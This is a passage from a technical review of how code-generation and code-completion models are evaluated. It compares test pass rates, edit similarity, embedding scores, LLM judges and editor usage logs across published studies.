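### Why code that fails its tests can be useful

Partial credit makes more sense when a programmer will edit the code. Evtikhiev and colleagues give the example of removing `None` values from a dictionary. One generated snippet builds a filtered dictionary but has an extra bracket and would also remove zeros. Another only lists the dictionary's values. Both would fail the tests and neither is an exact match, but the first is much easier to repair.

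Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, measured how much programmers value such code. They recruited 49 professional programmers from a large technology company and analysed the answers of 46. The code came from five models working on HumanEval problems. For each problem, a programmer saw the description, the tests, the reference and one generated solution, and gave three ratings on a five-point scale:

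1. Accuracy: whether the two pieces of code do the same thing. The programmers did not yet know which one a model had written.
2. Value: how useful the generated code would be as a starting point.
3. Effort: how much work it would take to turn the generated code into a correct solution similar to the reference.

Human graders' ratings of value had a correlation of 0.94 with low effort and 0.87 with accuracy. Among the automatic metrics, passing the tests had a correlation of 0.61 with value, compared with 0.48 for edit similarity and 0.36 for BLEU. The study did not test EM.

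The tests also predicted effort better than edit similarity did (0.62 against about 0.5), which surprised Dibia and colleagues because edit similarity counts edits. But those are the edits needed to turn the code into the reference, which may be far more than the edits needed to make it work. For example, a correct loop needs no edits, but its edit similarity will be low if the reference uses recursion.

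Of the 77 solutions that passed the tests, programmers rated 75 at least "somewhat useful". They gave the same rating to 90 of the 213 that failed (42%). One of those was meant to count the even and odd digits of a number but failed on negative numbers. Its edit similarity to the reference was 0.93, and taking the absolute value first would fix it.

Dibia and colleagues then combined the two kinds of metric:

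combined score = the smaller of 1 and (pass + edit similarity)

Here "pass" is 1 if the code passes the tests and 0 if it fails. Code that passes scores 1, however different it looks from the reference, and code that fails gets its edit similarity as partial credit, so the digit counter scores 0.93 instead of 0. The combined score correlated with rated value at 0.70, up from 0.61 for the tests alone. Replacing edit similarity with EM would add nothing to the tests, because code identical to a working reference passes them anyway.

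The choice of problems probably exaggerates both the 42% and the benefit of combining the metrics. For the largest model, the tests and edit similarity agreed on about 70% of HumanEval problems, but Dibia and colleagues chose problems so that the two disagreed on two-thirds of them. Half of those were failures that looked a lot like the reference. In a random sample, failing code would usually look less like the reference and be harder to repair.

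The ratings also reflect expected effort rather than actual effort, since nobody edited any code. The question about effort mentioned a solution similar to the reference, which may have slightly raised the agreement between edit similarity and the ratings. Failing code is valuable only if someone will read and correct it, so the tests alone are the better guide when a program runs generated code without review.

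### Embedding scores

Human grading is too slow to repeat for every new model, so researchers have looked for automatic metrics less literal than EM. One such metric uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to tokens according to their context. Tokens with similar roles tend to get similar numbers. The metric pairs each token in the output with the most similar token in the reference and averages the similarities, so renaming a variable lowers the score only slightly.

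Evtikhiev and colleagues suggest that embedding scores are a promising direction for code, because one of them, BERTScore, was among the metrics that agreed best with human graders on summaries of code. But an embedding score still measures resemblance to one reference. `count += 1` and `count -= 1` appear in similar contexts and may well get similar embeddings, although they change the count in opposite directions.

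### Language models as judges

The other approach is to ask a language model whether the code is correct. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025), a review of this research, reports that on one set of code translations, a model's scores correlated at 0.81 with human scores, compared with 0.34 for the best traditional metric.

Older models were much worse at judging correctness. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, had eight models judge 1,405 Java methods and 1,281 Python functions, and compared the verdicts with test results. The best judge, GPT-4-turbo, had a kappa of 0.21 on Java and 0.10 on Python, not far above chance.

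Crupi and colleagues also checked the tests. An empty method passed the tests for 9 of the 230 Java problems, and a single line returning a fixed value passed for another 17. They removed these problems before judging the models.

More recent models do far better. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, gave short Python and Java programs, some correct and some with a bug, to six models from different companies, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. The table compares their verdicts with GPT-4-turbo's and with EM on the security snippets. The tasks differ, so only the large gaps mean much:

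| Grader | Code | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM | Assembly snippets | 79% | 0% |
| EM | Python snippets | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | Java methods | 72% | 50% |
| GPT-4-turbo | Python functions | 46% | 35% |
| Six models from 2026 | Short Python and Java programs | 96% | 1% |

These rates determine how well each grader separates two systems. Suppose one system solves 60% of tasks and another solves 30%. With its error rates on Java, GPT-4-turbo would accept 63% of the first system's answers and 57% of the second's. With its match rate on Python, EM would score the systems at 26% and 13%, which is far too low for both but preserves the ratio. The judges from 2026 would give 58% and 30%, close to the true rates.

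Farrag measured these low error rates only after correcting the benchmarks. The published code for one benchmark defined its tests but never ran them. When a model rejected a program labeled correct, Farrag looked for an input that would make the program fail. This search found defects in 79 programs that had already passed an audit, so the models had been right to reject them. The check would have missed any defect that all six models overlooked, so the models' true error rates may be somewhat higher. The programs also come from well-known public benchmarks, which the models may have seen in training.

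The wording of the request also affects the verdict. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) found that asking models to explain their verdict and propose a fix raised the share of correct programs they rejected by about 19 percentage points on average. Farrag repeated this research with newer models and corrected labels and found an increase of only about 2 points, from 3.7% to 5.9%.

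Models from 2025 still had difficulty judging harder code. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 judges on pairs of programs written for contest problems. In each pair, one program passed all the tests and the other failed, so guessing would be right half the time. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the right program in 82% of the pairs. Its accuracy fell to 62% on the hardest pairs, but this is partly because the benchmark defines "hard" by how many of the leading judges got a pair wrong.

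Some judges' accuracy changed by up to 14% when the two programs swapped places. Removing comments from the code made judges less accurate on average, although comments don't affect what a program does. Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the code. Jiang and colleagues suspect that judges respond to style as well as correctness. If so, a judge can favour one system over another for reasons unrelated to correctness, as EM can when match rates differ.

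None of these judges was given a reference answer. For database queries, Kim and colleagues' judge agreed with experts much more closely when it had a reference to compare the query with, so a stored answer may still be worth having even when exact match isn't the metric.

The choice of judge can matter more than the choice of prompt. Farrag cites Mahmud's RTLReview-Bench, a test in which twelve current models reviewed chip designs written in Verilog. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but the share of correct designs they rejected ranged from 2% to 59%. Two evaluators who picked different judges from that group could report very different scores for the same system.

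## Evidence from completion tools in use

Editor logs record what programmers did with suggestions while working on their own projects, whereas the programmers' ratings of value in the previous section measure how useful code looks to someone reading it.

### What usage records add

Most completion tests remove a piece of a finished file, whereas editor logs record where programmers used completion. *Learning Autocompletion from Real-World Datasets* (Aye, Kim and Li, 2020) compared names in reviewed code committed to the code base at Facebook (now Meta) with names that programmers there accepted from a completion menu. The accepted names were longer (14.3 characters on average against 12.8), and a smaller share were local variables (30% against 35%). Programmers probably use completion less for names that are quick to type.

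Logs also contain unfinished code. *Language Models for Code Completion* (Izadi, Katzy and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,690 requests to a completion plugin. Only 48% of them just required the model to finish a line with nothing to the right of the cursor. In about 21%, a correct completion would have had to change existing code. Other requests came in the middle of a name or after a typing error. A test that deletes the end of a correct line includes none of these difficulties.

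Finally, logs show whether the programmer used the suggestion. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* and a Microsoft report on GitHub Copilot, both from 2026, define these measures:

| Measure | Definition | What can change it besides correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions divided by suggestions shown | How selective the tool is about showing suggestions |
| Cancel rate | Share of suggestions the programmer explicitly cancels, for example with the escape key | How much the display gets in the way |
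| Ratio of completed code | Share of all characters written that came from completion | Length of the suggestions |
| Accepted and retained characters | Accepted characters not reverted after 30 seconds or 5 minutes | Length and number of suggestions |

*Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) counts only the characters completed in its offline evaluation. The ratio of completed code can't be computed offline, because accepting one suggestion changes what the programmer types next.

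*How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (2026) measures retention more finely, as the share of a completion that remains after a series of edits. This measure counts deletions and replacements but not additions, so unlike edit similarity, it does not fall when a developer keeps the whole completion and adds more code.

### How suggestions influence the reference

In a completion tool's logs, a suggestion can change the reference it is scored against, because the programmer often sees the suggestion before writing the line that later serves as the reference. This can't happen in a test made from old code, where the reference exists before the model generates anything. Suppose a programmer would have typed `i += 1`, but the editor offers `i = i + 1` and the programmer accepts it. The suggestion now matches the reference exactly, although it would not have matched if the editor had not shown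 it.

Exact match (EM) against logged code favours the tool that was in use when the log was recorded. Suppose two models each get half of all lines right, and 60% of their correct lines match what programmers would have written unaided. Both have an EM of 30%. If the first model is in use and programmers accept half of its correct suggestions unchanged, those lines all match the log. This raises the match rate among its correct lines to 80% and its EM to 40%. If the second model's correct lines still match 60% of the time, its EM on the same log is 30%, ten points lower, although the two models are equally accurate. An evaluator could avoid this by hiding suggestions on a random sample of requests and using only the lines written for those requests as references.

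*Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) describes a suggestion's similarity to the code the developer eventually writes as a predictor of acceptance. Part of that relationship is automatic, because an accepted suggestion becomes the developer's code.

An accepted suggestion isn't necessarily correct. In *To Tab or Not to Tab* (2026), participants on average accepted 18.4 suggestions and modified accepted code 17.7 times. The study also included incorrect suggestions as attention checks, to see whether participants would accept them.

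The timing of a suggestion can affect acceptance more than the code does. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) describes a filter that determines whether to request a suggestion from the model, based on signals such as typing speed and without using the code itself. Over four months of use, the acceptance rate rose from 18.4% to 34.2%, and the filter blocked 35% of calls to the model.

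Better selection can't explain all of that rise. Of 1,000 suggestions, programmers would have accepted 184 without the filter. Even if the filter removed 350 suggestions and all of them were unwanted, acceptance would reach only 184/650, or 28%. Something else must have changed too, such as the mix of users or how closely they read suggestions once there were fewer.

### Two studies of completion menus at Facebook

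Aye and colleagues trained the same kinds of model on three sets of code in Hack, Facebook's dialect of PHP: committed files, snapshots of files that programmers were editing, and 3.4 million completions that programmers had accepted. They tested each model on committed code and on accepted completions it had not seen. Then they put the models into the company's editor, where each could move up to three names to the top of the menu. Thousands of programmers took part in these A/B tests, in which chance decided who got which model. The table shows the results for the Transformer, a type of neural network:

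| Training data | Top-1 accuracy, committed code | Top-1 accuracy, real completions | Accepted suggestions per programmer per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed code | 46.2% | 20.3% | 18.1 |
| Snapshots of files being edited | 32.3% | 19.3% | 18.2 |
| Accepted completions | 31.9% | 33.1% | 19.2 |

The model trained on committed code lost more than half of its accuracy when tested on real completions. The test on committed code also ranked the two models in the wrong order. The model trained on accepted completions scored 14 points lower on that test, but programmers accepted 6.2% more suggestions from it. It scored higher on the test of real completions. A simpler model that counts token sequences showed the same pattern, with a 5.7% increase in use.

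Aye and colleagues also conclude that training on snapshots made no difference to use, but they base this on a high p-value, which doesn't prove that two averages are equal. Their figures for the Transformer are compatible with anything from about 5% less use to 7% more.

Recorded selections are biased. They include only names that programmers accepted from the menu, so a name that someone typed in full never becomes a reference. If programmers tend to pick names near the top, a model also scores higher for reproducing the original menu's order.

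*Improving Code Autocompletion with Transfer Learning*, a follow-up from the same company, allows a more direct comparison of MRR with use. In the offline tests, its models reordered the editor's own menus. The best model of one type had an MRR@3 of 0.50 in Hack (99.5 names per menu on average) and 0.64 in Python (26.3 names), probably partly because the Python menus were shorter. All three online tests used Hack programmers, so the Python scores can't be compared with use in the same way.

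The first online test added a final round of training on accepted completions. The second added an initial round on code from the editor. The table compares these two with the main results from 2020:

| Change to the model | MRR on real completions | Relative change in MRR | Change in accepted suggestions per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020: accepted completions instead of committed code, counting model | 0.145 → 0.250 | +72% | +5.7% |
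| 2020: the same change, Transformer | 0.267 → 0.408 | +53% | +6.2% |
| 2021: final training on accepted completions | 0.479 → 0.499 | +4% | +3.9% |
| 2021: initial training on editor code | 0.451 → 0.499 | +11% | +6.6% |

In all four comparisons, the model with the higher MRR got more use. However, the size of the MRR gain did not predict the size of the gain in use, since an 11% increase in MRR and a 53% increase came with about the same change in use. The two papers' MRR scores are not fully comparable, because the 2020 tests counted the first ten suggestions and the 2021 tests only the first three. The 2020 models also had to predict names in offline tests without the editor's list, which they could choose from in actual use. The lack of a list probably made the offline differences between the models larger.

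Better ranking may also have little effect on how many suggestions programmers accept. A programmer whose intended name is fifth in the menu can still select it, or type another letter to shorten the menu. Either way, the log records one accepted suggestion, as it would if the name had come first. Better ranking may therefore save time that this measure does not detect.

In the third test in 2021, developers used a model 3.6% more when it had first trained on committed code. The paper gives no MRR for the two models in that test, so it can't show whether the offline gain was similar.

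Both papers describe running each test until the result was statistically significant, which makes chance findings more likely. If the researchers checked once a day for two weeks, two identical models would appear to differ about one time in five instead of one in twenty. Even without this problem, the p-values from 2021 imply 95% intervals of roughly 0.5% to 7% for the first test and 1% to 12% for the second. These results support using MRR on real selections to choose between two menu rankers, but not to predict how much more people will use the better one.

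### Code4Me

Izadi and colleagues studied whole-line completion with Code4Me, a free plugin for two code editors. From June 2022 to July 2023, they collected more than 600,000 valid completions in twelve programming languages from 1,203 users. The plugin requested a completion from each of three public models (InCoder, UniXcoder and CodeGPT) and showed the distinct completions in random order among the editor's own suggestions. Thirty seconds later, it recorded the line as it then stood to use as the reference.

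The researchers used six metrics, including EM, edit similarity and acceptance rate. For lack of space, the main text includes only the acceptance rate, which averaged 4.9%, and ROUGE-L, which measures how many tokens two texts share in the same order. The EM results are in the paper's supplementary data.

Student projects measured EM with the same plugin. *User Evaluation of InCoder Based on Statement Completion* reports an EM of 22% and an edit similarity of 53% for InCoder on Python. De Weerdt's *A User Evaluation of UniXcoder Using Statement Completion in a Real-World Setting* reports an EM of 62.5% for the UniXcoder suggestions that users selected. The UniXcoder figure mainly measures how often users kept a suggestion unchanged, because a selected suggestion is already in the file. More than a third of the selected suggestions no longer matched the line 30 seconds later.

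Offline tests ranked the three models correctly but greatly overestimated their scores. InCoder, the best of them, reached a ROUGE-L above 60 offline but never exceeded 40 in any language when programmers used it. Izadi and colleagues suggest that finished files give a model more useful context than code in progress. The reference may also contribute to the gap, since it is taken after 30 seconds, when a programmer who paused or changed direction may not have finished the intended line.

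Similarity to the reference did not always predict whether programmers accepted a suggestion. Java and Python had similar ROUGE-L scores, but programmers accepted more suggestions in Java. Izadi and colleagues suggest that completion is more worthwhile in Java because its code is longer.

For the 1,690 requests in the manual study, annotators labelled the likely causes of failure for each model's answer. About 66% of the labels blamed the model, for example for a wrong variable name, and 24% blamed the way the plugin used it, such as asking for a completion in the middle of a word. The other 9% (771 labels) were for answers that the user had overridden:

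| Label | Answers | Matches the final line | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but not accepted | 605 | Yes | No |
| Valid but not preferred | 112 | No | No |
| Accepted but changed | 54 | No | Yes |

In the largest group, the false negatives came from acceptance rather than EM. The programmer did not accept the model's suggestion but ended up with exactly the same line, either by typing it or by taking it from another tool. For 163 of these suggestions, there was code to the right of the cursor that two of the models could not see, and accepting the suggestion might have overwritten it.

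These counts also give a rough match rate for single lines, which the line-completion benchmarks could not provide. Of the 717 usable answers that programmers did not accept, 605 (84%) were identical to the final line. The true rate could be lower, because the annotators judged validity by reading and may have rejected some working alternatives for using a different variable or function. Some programmers may also have copied a suggestion by hand after seeing it. Still, the figure is close to the result for short assembly snippets, where 79% of correct answers matched.

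### Reports from tool makers in 2025 and 2026

More recent evidence comes mainly from companies reporting on their own products. They have an interest in showing that a new model is better, and they choose which benchmarks and usage figures to publish.

JetBrains, which makes code editors, describes its own completion models in a paper by Pavlichenko, Garanina and colleagues (2025), *Mellum*. The models went through three stages of training, and two benchmarks disagree about the last stage:

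| Stage | EM, JetBrains's own benchmark | EM, RepoBench |
|---|---|---|
| General training on code | 17.6% | 27.5% |
| Training on realistic completions | 30.4% | 28.5% |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 42.7% | 24.4% |

RepoBench, a public benchmark, scores only the first line a model generates. JetBrains's benchmark scores the whole completion, so it penalises a model for writing too much. Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B, an open model that tends to write too much, scored 36.4% on RepoBench and 3.2% on JetBrains's benchmark. Stopping at the right point matters in an editor, which is an argument for scoring the whole completion. But JetBrains used the same software to choose completion points for its training data and its benchmark, which probably favours its own models.

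Pavlichenko and colleagues also rated completions by hand for usefulness. EM agreed with these ratings moderately for single-line completions (a kappa of 0.49) but poorly for multi-line ones (0.28). The company's own metric agreed more closely, with kappas of 0.57 and 0.61. It counts lines from the top of a completion until it reaches one that does not closely resemble any line of the reference.

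The usage figures compare a model similar to Mellum with a much smaller one that runs on the user's computer, so they don't show which benchmark was right. For Go code, the larger model raised the ratio of completed code from 0.37 to 0.46, but the acceptance rate fell from 42% to 38%.

ByteDance compared the same two approaches offline and in use. *Diff Diffusion* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and changes several places at once. EM was a training goal, since the last stage of training rewarded the model only when its edited code was identical to the target, and subtracted a penalty for repetition.

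| | Previous model | Diff Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a public test of edits | 83.2% | 81.3% |
| Correct edits on ByteDance's own test | 45.9% | 50.0% |
| Acceptance rate in use | 23.8% | 24.0% |
| Accepted lines per user | 93.6 | 102.6 |
| Typical response time | 116 ms | 71 ms |

The acceptance rate hardly changed, which neither offline result predicted. Accepted lines rose by 9.6%, but this may be due more to faster responses than to better edits. Xu and colleagues found that the number of characters contributed after each user input stayed about the same (1.06 against 1.05). People may therefore have done more editing, or the accepted edits may have covered more lines with fewer changes in each.

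The largest comparison comes from Microsoft. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Gong, Liggett et al., 2026) describes 20 candidate models that completed A/B tests with Copilot users. Before each test, the team scored the candidates on some or all of five offline benchmarks. One benchmark runs unit tests on completed code, others use a language model as a judge, and none uses plain EM.

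The benchmark with unit tests correlated only weakly with accepted and retained characters. The rank correlation was between 0.07 and 0.36, depending on the development phase and how long the characters had to be retained. Another benchmark, which replays recorded editing sessions, correlated more strongly with dismissed suggestions (0.84 and 0.60 in the two phases) than with accepted ones (0.25 and 0.05). Models that scored well on it may simply have made more suggestions.

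None of these correlations was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. This is weak evidence against offline testing in general, because each correlation is based on only 8 to 10 experiments. The candidates were also successive versions of one system, and most had already passed offline screening, so they may have differed little in quality.

A model can score better offline and still do worse in use. The final model passed the tests on 82.3% of multi-line completions, up from 75.9% for its predecessor, but in the A/B test the number of characters retained after 30 seconds fell by 13% and dismissed suggestions rose by 12%. The comparison is not exact, because the predecessor ran alongside a separate completion model in the product.

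Gong, Liggett and colleagues then tested the same model with four changes to the editor software. Dismissals were 10% lower than with the old system, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The drop in retained characters was no longer statistically significant. One change stopped the editor from showing an ignored suggestion again in a different form. With the model held fixed, that change alone reduced dismissals by 22%.
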